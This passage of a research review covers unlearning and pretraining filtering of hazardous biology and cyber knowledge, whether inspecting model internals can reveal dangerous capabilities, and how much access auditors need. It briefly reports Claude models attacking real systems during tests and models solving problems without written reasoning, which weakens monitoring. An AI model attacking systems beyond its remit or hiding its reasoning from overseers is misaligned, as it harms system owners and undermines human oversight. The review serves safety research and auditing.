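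These results mostly concern models from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about how well the methods would work on the strongest current models.

### Controlling what a model learns

Developers can avoid having to remove hazardous knowledge from a model by leaving hazardous documents out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might bear on biological threats. In one version, they removed every flagged document, which was about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for the final phase. In another, they used a classifier to check the flagged documents from the final phase and kept the ones that seemed harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

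To reduce guessing tricks, O'Brien and colleagues also scored each possible answer separately, without showing the model the list of options. The filtered models then did no better than chance. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, filtering lowered scores somewhat less than the best post-training methods did. The researchers saw no overall loss of ability outside biology. Their test of retained abilities included high-school and college biology, but left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap with the benchmark. Virology is one of the subjects that suffered most under RMU, so the test omits some of the legitimate knowledge most at risk.

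O'Brien and colleagues think that filtering suits precise scientific knowledge because a model learns it from a small share of its training documents. Attempts to filter out toxic language have been less successful, and they suspect that a tendency like toxicity does not depend on specific documents in the same way. If they are right, specialized knowledge could be easier to keep out of a model than a simple fact. Many documents mention that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and a filter would have to catch nearly all of them. However, filtering does not stop a model from using hazardous information in its prompt.

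Filters also make mistakes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* has a precision of 44% when it catches 98% of hazardous documents, so more than half of what it flags is harmless. They tried a different approach, which decides in advance where a model will store a subject:

1. Reserve some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the subject.
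2. When the model reads text about the subject, let only the reserved part learn from it.
3. When the model reads text that is clearly about something else, switch the reserved part off, so that the model learns to manage without it.
4. When the classifier is unsure about a text, train the whole model as usual.
5. After training, set the reserved part to zero.

The researchers used this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. They compared it with two ways of filtering the training data, one that left out biology articles and a stricter one that also left out medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any given level of performance on other subjects, including those closest to biology, their method made the model worse at predicting biology text than either filter did. It needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same general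 performance.

A further experiment suggests why the method worked. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled some of the text, the model still learned that text mostly in the reserved part. With filtering, a model would learn the contents of any hazardous document the filter missed, whereas here step 5 would delete much of what the model had learned from such a document.

This experiment is the strongest evidence that a whole subject can have a location inside a model. But the model was tiny, and the researchers measured how well it predicted text, not whether it could answer questions. They also removed biology as a whole, so they did not have to separate hazardous biology from the biology a doctor needs.

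Filtering has also become more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They consider filtering safer than current post-training safeguards, and suggest that a developer could offer a filtered model to the public and a full one to trusted users. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Rathi and Radford's filtering reduced performance on the target subject more in larger models, up to 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size they tested. This is encouraging, but the largest commercial models are far bigger.

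### Why a hazardous subject is a harder target

Hazardous subjects are much larger targets than sets of simple facts. Guo and colleagues edited 16 or 64 facts at a time, or one sport out of three. The hazardous biology collection that O'Brien and colleagues used has 24,453 documents, and the 1,273 biology questions cover only a sample of what those documents contain. A method can therefore remove every answer on the test and leave behind related knowledge that the test doesn't cover.

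The facts within a hazardous subject also depend on one another. Each athlete's sport is a separate fact, so a model can lose one and retain the others. In biology, a model that has lost one statement may still retain the general principles that imply it. Edits to medical facts often failed to carry over to clinical scenarios, and removals could fail in the same way.

Damage to legitimate knowledge is harder to avoid when removing hazardous knowledge, because the two often overlap. Hazardous and legitimate virology, for example, share most of their concepts and vocabulary. A model can forget facts about basketball players and keep 99.5% of those about other athletes because the two groups share little except the form of the question. Even a perfect unlearning method would need someone to decide where hazardous knowledge ends and legitimate knowledge begins, and the WMDP paper reports that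 many questions were close to that line.

Removed knowledge can sometimes return, and how much returns depends on the removal method for both hazardous subjects and simple facts. In Guo and colleagues' test on facts about athletes, as much as 63% of the lost accuracy came back after edits based on causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Training the whole model or randomly chosen components was again competitive with editing the lookup layers. Their CounterFact test was too weak to separate the methods, since no more than 7% came back with any of them.

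For hazardous biology, O'Brien and colleagues found filtering more than ten times as durable as the best post-training methods they tested. Shilov and colleagues found their method about seven times as durable as RMU and roughly as durable as strict filtering. The two ratios are not comparable because the studies used different models and targets. Both results favor intervening during training, though neither protection is permanent.

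### Does localization fail, or has nobody tried it properly?

Localization may have a weak record on hazardous subjects because knowledge of a broad subject isn't stored in a specific part of the model. Some evidence supports this explanation. When Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every player in one sport to golf, instead of editing selected athletes, most ways of choosing components worked about equally well. Suppressing SAE features did no better than RMU, which does not try to locate the knowledge. A model may also use the same components for hazardous and legitimate biology, in which case no choice of components could separate the two.

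The other explanation is that researchers have studied hazardous knowledge less carefully than simple facts. For CounterFact, Guo and colleagues traced which MLP layers supply the components that extract the answer. Farrell and colleagues chose features by how often they were active on hazardous text. Frequent activation shows that a feature responds to the topic, but not that the model uses it to retrieve knowledge.

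Their tools may also have been too coarse. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, suppressed SAE features to make models forget invented authors, and measured

selectivity = increase in loss on the target author / increase in loss on other authors

In GPT-2 Large, selectivity rose from 1.08 to 5.52 as the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 64,000. It rose from 3.08 to 6.06 in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters but fell slightly in GPT-2 Small. Selectivity is a ratio, so it does not measure how much a model forgot, and even a selectivity of 6 means some harm to other authors. Still, the increases suggest that a larger SAE might have separated hazardous from harmless biology better than the one Farrell and colleagues used. Hatua and colleagues found no layer that worked best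 across models, and they have not yet tested their findings on WMDP.

The existing studies fit the second explanation better, since none has used Guo and colleagues' approach on a hazardous subject. The approach is hard to apply there because their method for athletes needs a small set of possible answers, and their method for CounterFact needs a short answer whose score can be tracked. Much of what matters in a hazardous subject consists of explanations and procedures, which have neither. Even with better localization, the gain might be modest, because training the whole model worked nearly as well as training only the lookup layers on the basketball test.

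Researchers could test both explanations without hazardous material by writing short factual questions about a harmless subject that has closely related ones, such as honeybee biology within insect biology. They could then try to remove a single fact, a group of related facts and the whole subject from the same model, each time comparing edits to the lookup layers with edits to random components and to the whole model. If the advantage of editing the lookup layers shrank steadily as the target grew, even with the same care at each step, breadth would be the likely cause. If the advantage lasted, researchers could next ask the model for longer explanations and check whether it could still answer questions about wasps.

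## Can inspecting a model's internals reveal a dangerous technical capability?

Interpretability methods developed on simple facts can help an auditor establish that a model represents the subject of computer network attacks, or that it can answer questions about them. No published audit appears to have used these methods to establish that a model can carry out such an attack. The public evidence about dangerous capabilities comes mainly from testing what models do.

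### Topic, knowledge and ability

A probe or feature that recognizes text about network security shows that the model represents the topic, as nearly any model trained on internet text will. Such detectors are useful for monitoring conversations. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used single MLP neurons in open models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Detecting what a conversation is about doesn't show what the model could do to help.

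Evaluators usually test whether a model can answer questions by asking it, as the WMDP benchmark does. Internal methods can provide additional information when the answers are misleading. For example, the medical model gave the same letter for nearly every hospital note, but its activations still separated the disease chapters.

The third question is about a long series of actions. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a test in which models had to break into a simulated company network without human help. The network, called Zero Energy, had strong security controls and no deliberately planted weakness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 11 completed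 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 of model usage, and GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168.

The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result shows an ability that no list of facts or features would have established, but under these conditions it doesn't show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a real, defended company.

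GPT-5.6 Sol failed even though it knew something about the subject. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation carried out with OpenAI, it solved 34 of 226 security challenges involving real systems, compared with 86 for GPT-6 Astra. A probe for cybersecurity text would presumably work on both models, so an auditor could not have used it to determine which one could take over the network.

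Some of the difference between two such models could come from reliability rather than knowledge of the subject. Suppose a task has 30 steps, all of which must succeed, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. It completes the task in 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, of attempts. Suppose a second model is the same except that it notices each failure and retries that step once, with the same chance of success. Each step then succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the model completes the task in about 93% of attempts. The second model knows no more about networks than the first, so a search for features related to networks could give the same result for both.

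This example is simplified, but the institute did see similar behavior. According to Constantin, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. These skills are useful for many tasks, so an auditor looking only for components specific to cybersecurity might overlook them.

A dangerous capability may also depend on software outside the model. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which only one model, Claude Mythos, finished breaking into a live network. Cheap software that supports a model during the task then closed the gap. Even a perfect description of the other models' weights would have left out this software, which helped determine the result. The behavioral test also underestimated those models when it was run without the software.

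### What do current audits measure?

Developers tend to define dangerous capabilities by the tasks a model can do. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity threshold if it can do either of two things without step-by-step human direction. One is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical real-world systems. The other is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. It would be hard to show that a model meets this definition without having it attempt something similar. OpenAI took a precautionary approach to GPT-6 Astra before release, stating that preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. According to Constantin, the AI Security Institute later said its results supported this rating for both Astra models.

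Biology requires different tests, since much of the danger lies in what a person could do with a model's help. For Claude Mythos Preview, the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) has sections on expert red teaming, in which specialists probe the model for dangerous help, and on automated evaluations. It also has sections on two uplift trials, one about a virology protocol and the other about a catastrophic biology scenario. An uplift trial measures how much a model improves people's performance on a task:

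uplift = average score with the model − average score without it

None of Anthropic's headings for its chemical and biological results mentions probes or SAE features. For cybersecurity, Anthropic compared Claude Mythos 5.1 with earlier models on tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which also measure performance. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a capability report by the independent evaluator METR, according to the contents of Mowshowitz's review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

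Anthropic uses evidence from model internals in its safety work, but mostly for purposes other than detecting dangerous technical capabilities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the company's interpretability team has shifted from a long-term attempt to understand models fully toward research with more immediate uses. These include monitoring for misaligned behavior that a model's written reasoning does not reveal, and finding out why unwanted behavior occurred. Some of the team's investigations concerned incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during tests. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its context influenced it.

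In those cases, the model had already shown that it could attack a real system by doing so, and internal evidence can help explain why it did. An auditor who wants to know whether a model has a capability before an incident has a harder problem, because there may be no behavior to explain.

### How much access does an auditor need?

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need more than the ability to send a model inputs and read its outputs. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so they may miss rare failures. With this access alone, they also can't study the parts of a system separately, which makes it hard to tell, for instance, whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter around it. A model's explanation of its own answer may also be inaccurate. With access to the weights and activations,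 auditors can search for failures more efficiently, examine the mechanisms behind them and study how the model behaves after further training. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documentation, such as information about the training data and the developer's internal tests.

The opposing case is that a model is dangerous because of what it can do, which behavioral tests measure directly. If GPT-6.2 Astra takes over a protected network in 12 out of 12 attempts, an auditor doesn't need to find a corresponding feature to know that it has this capability. An internal measurement is indirect, and an auditor would have to compare it with behavior anyway to interpret it. Behavioral tests also apply to skills that nobody has traced inside a model, including every procedure discussed so far.

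This argument is very convincing when a model succeeds but much less so when it fails. The Booz Allen models failed with one set of software and did much better with another. A model may also fail because the test asks for its knowledge in a format it handles poorly, or because it does not make a full attempt. Internal evidence could be most useful in these cases because it could give the auditor a reason to keep testing.

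A model may still have knowledge after unlearning, even if it scores low on a test of that knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined published models that other researchers had trained to forget cybersecurity texts. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge, and that individual neurons help to show how. Here, inspection corrected the impression given by a behavioral test. But showing that a model still has knowledge does not show that it could carry out an attack.

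The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Much of what Casper and colleagues want from deeper access would strengthen behavioral tests, because even a more efficient search for failures finds them by observing what the model does. One can accept their case for access and still doubt that anyone can identify a dangerous ability from a model's features.

Models' written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how they solve problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This strengthens the case for inspecting models' internals, but it doesn't show whether current tools can find what an auditor is looking for.

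### False alarms and misses

Suppose an auditor searches 200 models for a feature linked to some technical task and then has every model attempt the task. Half of the models turn out to be capable of it. These figures are invented:

| Models | Feature found | No feature found |
|---|---|---|
| 100 that can do the task | 60 | 40 |
| 100 that cannot do the task | 50 | 50 |

The 50 models with the feature but without the ability are false alarms. They may have been trained on a lot of text about the subject and have a feature that responds to its vocabulary. In the study of trade secret disputes, a classifier that only counted words did almost as well as the probes, so even a nearly perfect detector may reflect the input more than the model's competence. Language also has so much structure that a sparse autoencoder can find apparently meaningful features in a network with random weights, which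 has no technical ability. An auditor could reduce false alarms by running the same search on such a network, and by changing the feature to see whether performance on the task changes.

The 40 capable models in which the search found nothing are misses. One reason for a miss is that the capability may be spread across many components. For example, a model's success might depend on 1,000 neurons, each of which lowers the success rate by 0.05 percentage points when switched off alone. A search that flags neurons with an effect of at least one point would flag none of them, but if the effects add up, switching off all 1,000 would lower the success rate by 50 points.

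The search may also rely on an incomplete representation of the model. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that replacing the original activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually makes the model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This is a rough extrapolation, and SAEs have changed since then, but an ability could still depend on whatever the reconstruction leaves out. A search can also miss an ability because its prompts never call for it. Similarly, Kumar and colleagues found almost no preference between programming languages when they measured it in the middle of existing programs.

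The table also shows how little the auditor learns from finding nothing. The change in the odds that a model is capable is

odds after = odds before × P(no feature, if capable) / P(no feature, if not capable)

Half of the models are capable, so the odds start at 1. Finding no feature multiplies them by 0.40/0.50, or 0.8, which lowers the auditor's estimate only from 50% to 44%. Finding the feature would have raised it only to 60/110, or 55%.

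If the search found the feature in 99 of the 100 capable models and still raised 50 false alarms, finding nothing would lower the probability to about 2%. So failing to find a feature can be strong evidence, but only if the auditor has good reason to believe the search rarely misses.

It is hard to show that inspecting a model's internals can reveal the most dangerous abilities, because few models are known to have them. Suppose a search of model internals correctly identified both Astra models as able to take over Zero Energy. If the two cases were independent, a search that misses 78% of capable models would still get both right about 5% of the time (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05), so two successes don't rule out a very high miss rate. The two models are also closely related, so a search that works on both might not work on another company's model. Researchers could test the search on harmless tasks,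 where they would have many more models with and without the ability to compare, but a search that works for those tasks could still fail for a dangerous one.

### What if most neurons have one main job?

Researchers turned to SAEs partly because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, challenges this view. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

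These estimates come from preliminary audits. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the figure depends on which weak activations count and on what qualifies as one job. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", later "diy", and then "do it yourself". Cammarata sees this as one job expanding to related text, but someone with a stricter definition might count several.

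A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, tested whether short descriptions of neurons can predict their activity. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many specialized subnetworks. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text seldom resembles what the neuron responds to. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activity with activity simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. They also found that most neurons have one role, or one that is far more important than the others, though some have several unrelated roles.

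Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, came to a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This makes the failed attempt to explain neuron by neuron how a model recalls athletes' sports less discouraging, because a fact may involve many neurons and still be readable.

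However, a neuron with a single function can be involved in more than one subject. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that adds "John" both when the model recalls the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it recalls the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention John. An auditor who searched such descriptions for cybersecurity could easily miss the neuron. A developer who switched it off to remove knowledge of the tool might also damage the model's knowledge of the Bible.

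The size of large models is another difficulty. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen subnetworks, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These neurons are needed for good predictions in general, so a single fact may depend on far fewer. The reply does not test Cammarata's 90% estimate, which concerns what neurons do rather than how many are active.

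If the findings about single neurons hold up, auditors could work with the model's components instead of an SAE's approximation, which would remove one source of misses. They could also compare a model's neurons before and after further training. Shone and Dunlap found that this comparison helped an auditor discover hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models. For technical knowledge, the main benefit would be determining more accurately what a model knows, provided the neurons behind specialist facts are as readable as the ones studied so far.

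Understanding a model's neurons would not be enough to determine what the model can do. In the 30-step example, the more successful model differed only in noticing failures and trying again, and an auditor could understand every neuron involved in one step without knowing how often the model completes all 30. Researchers could test whether neuron descriptions help predict this by using them alone to predict which of many saved versions of a model can finish a long, harmless task, such as repairing a large broken program, and then having each version attempt it. The predictions would have to be more accurate than ones based on each version's size, amount of training and score on short programming questions.
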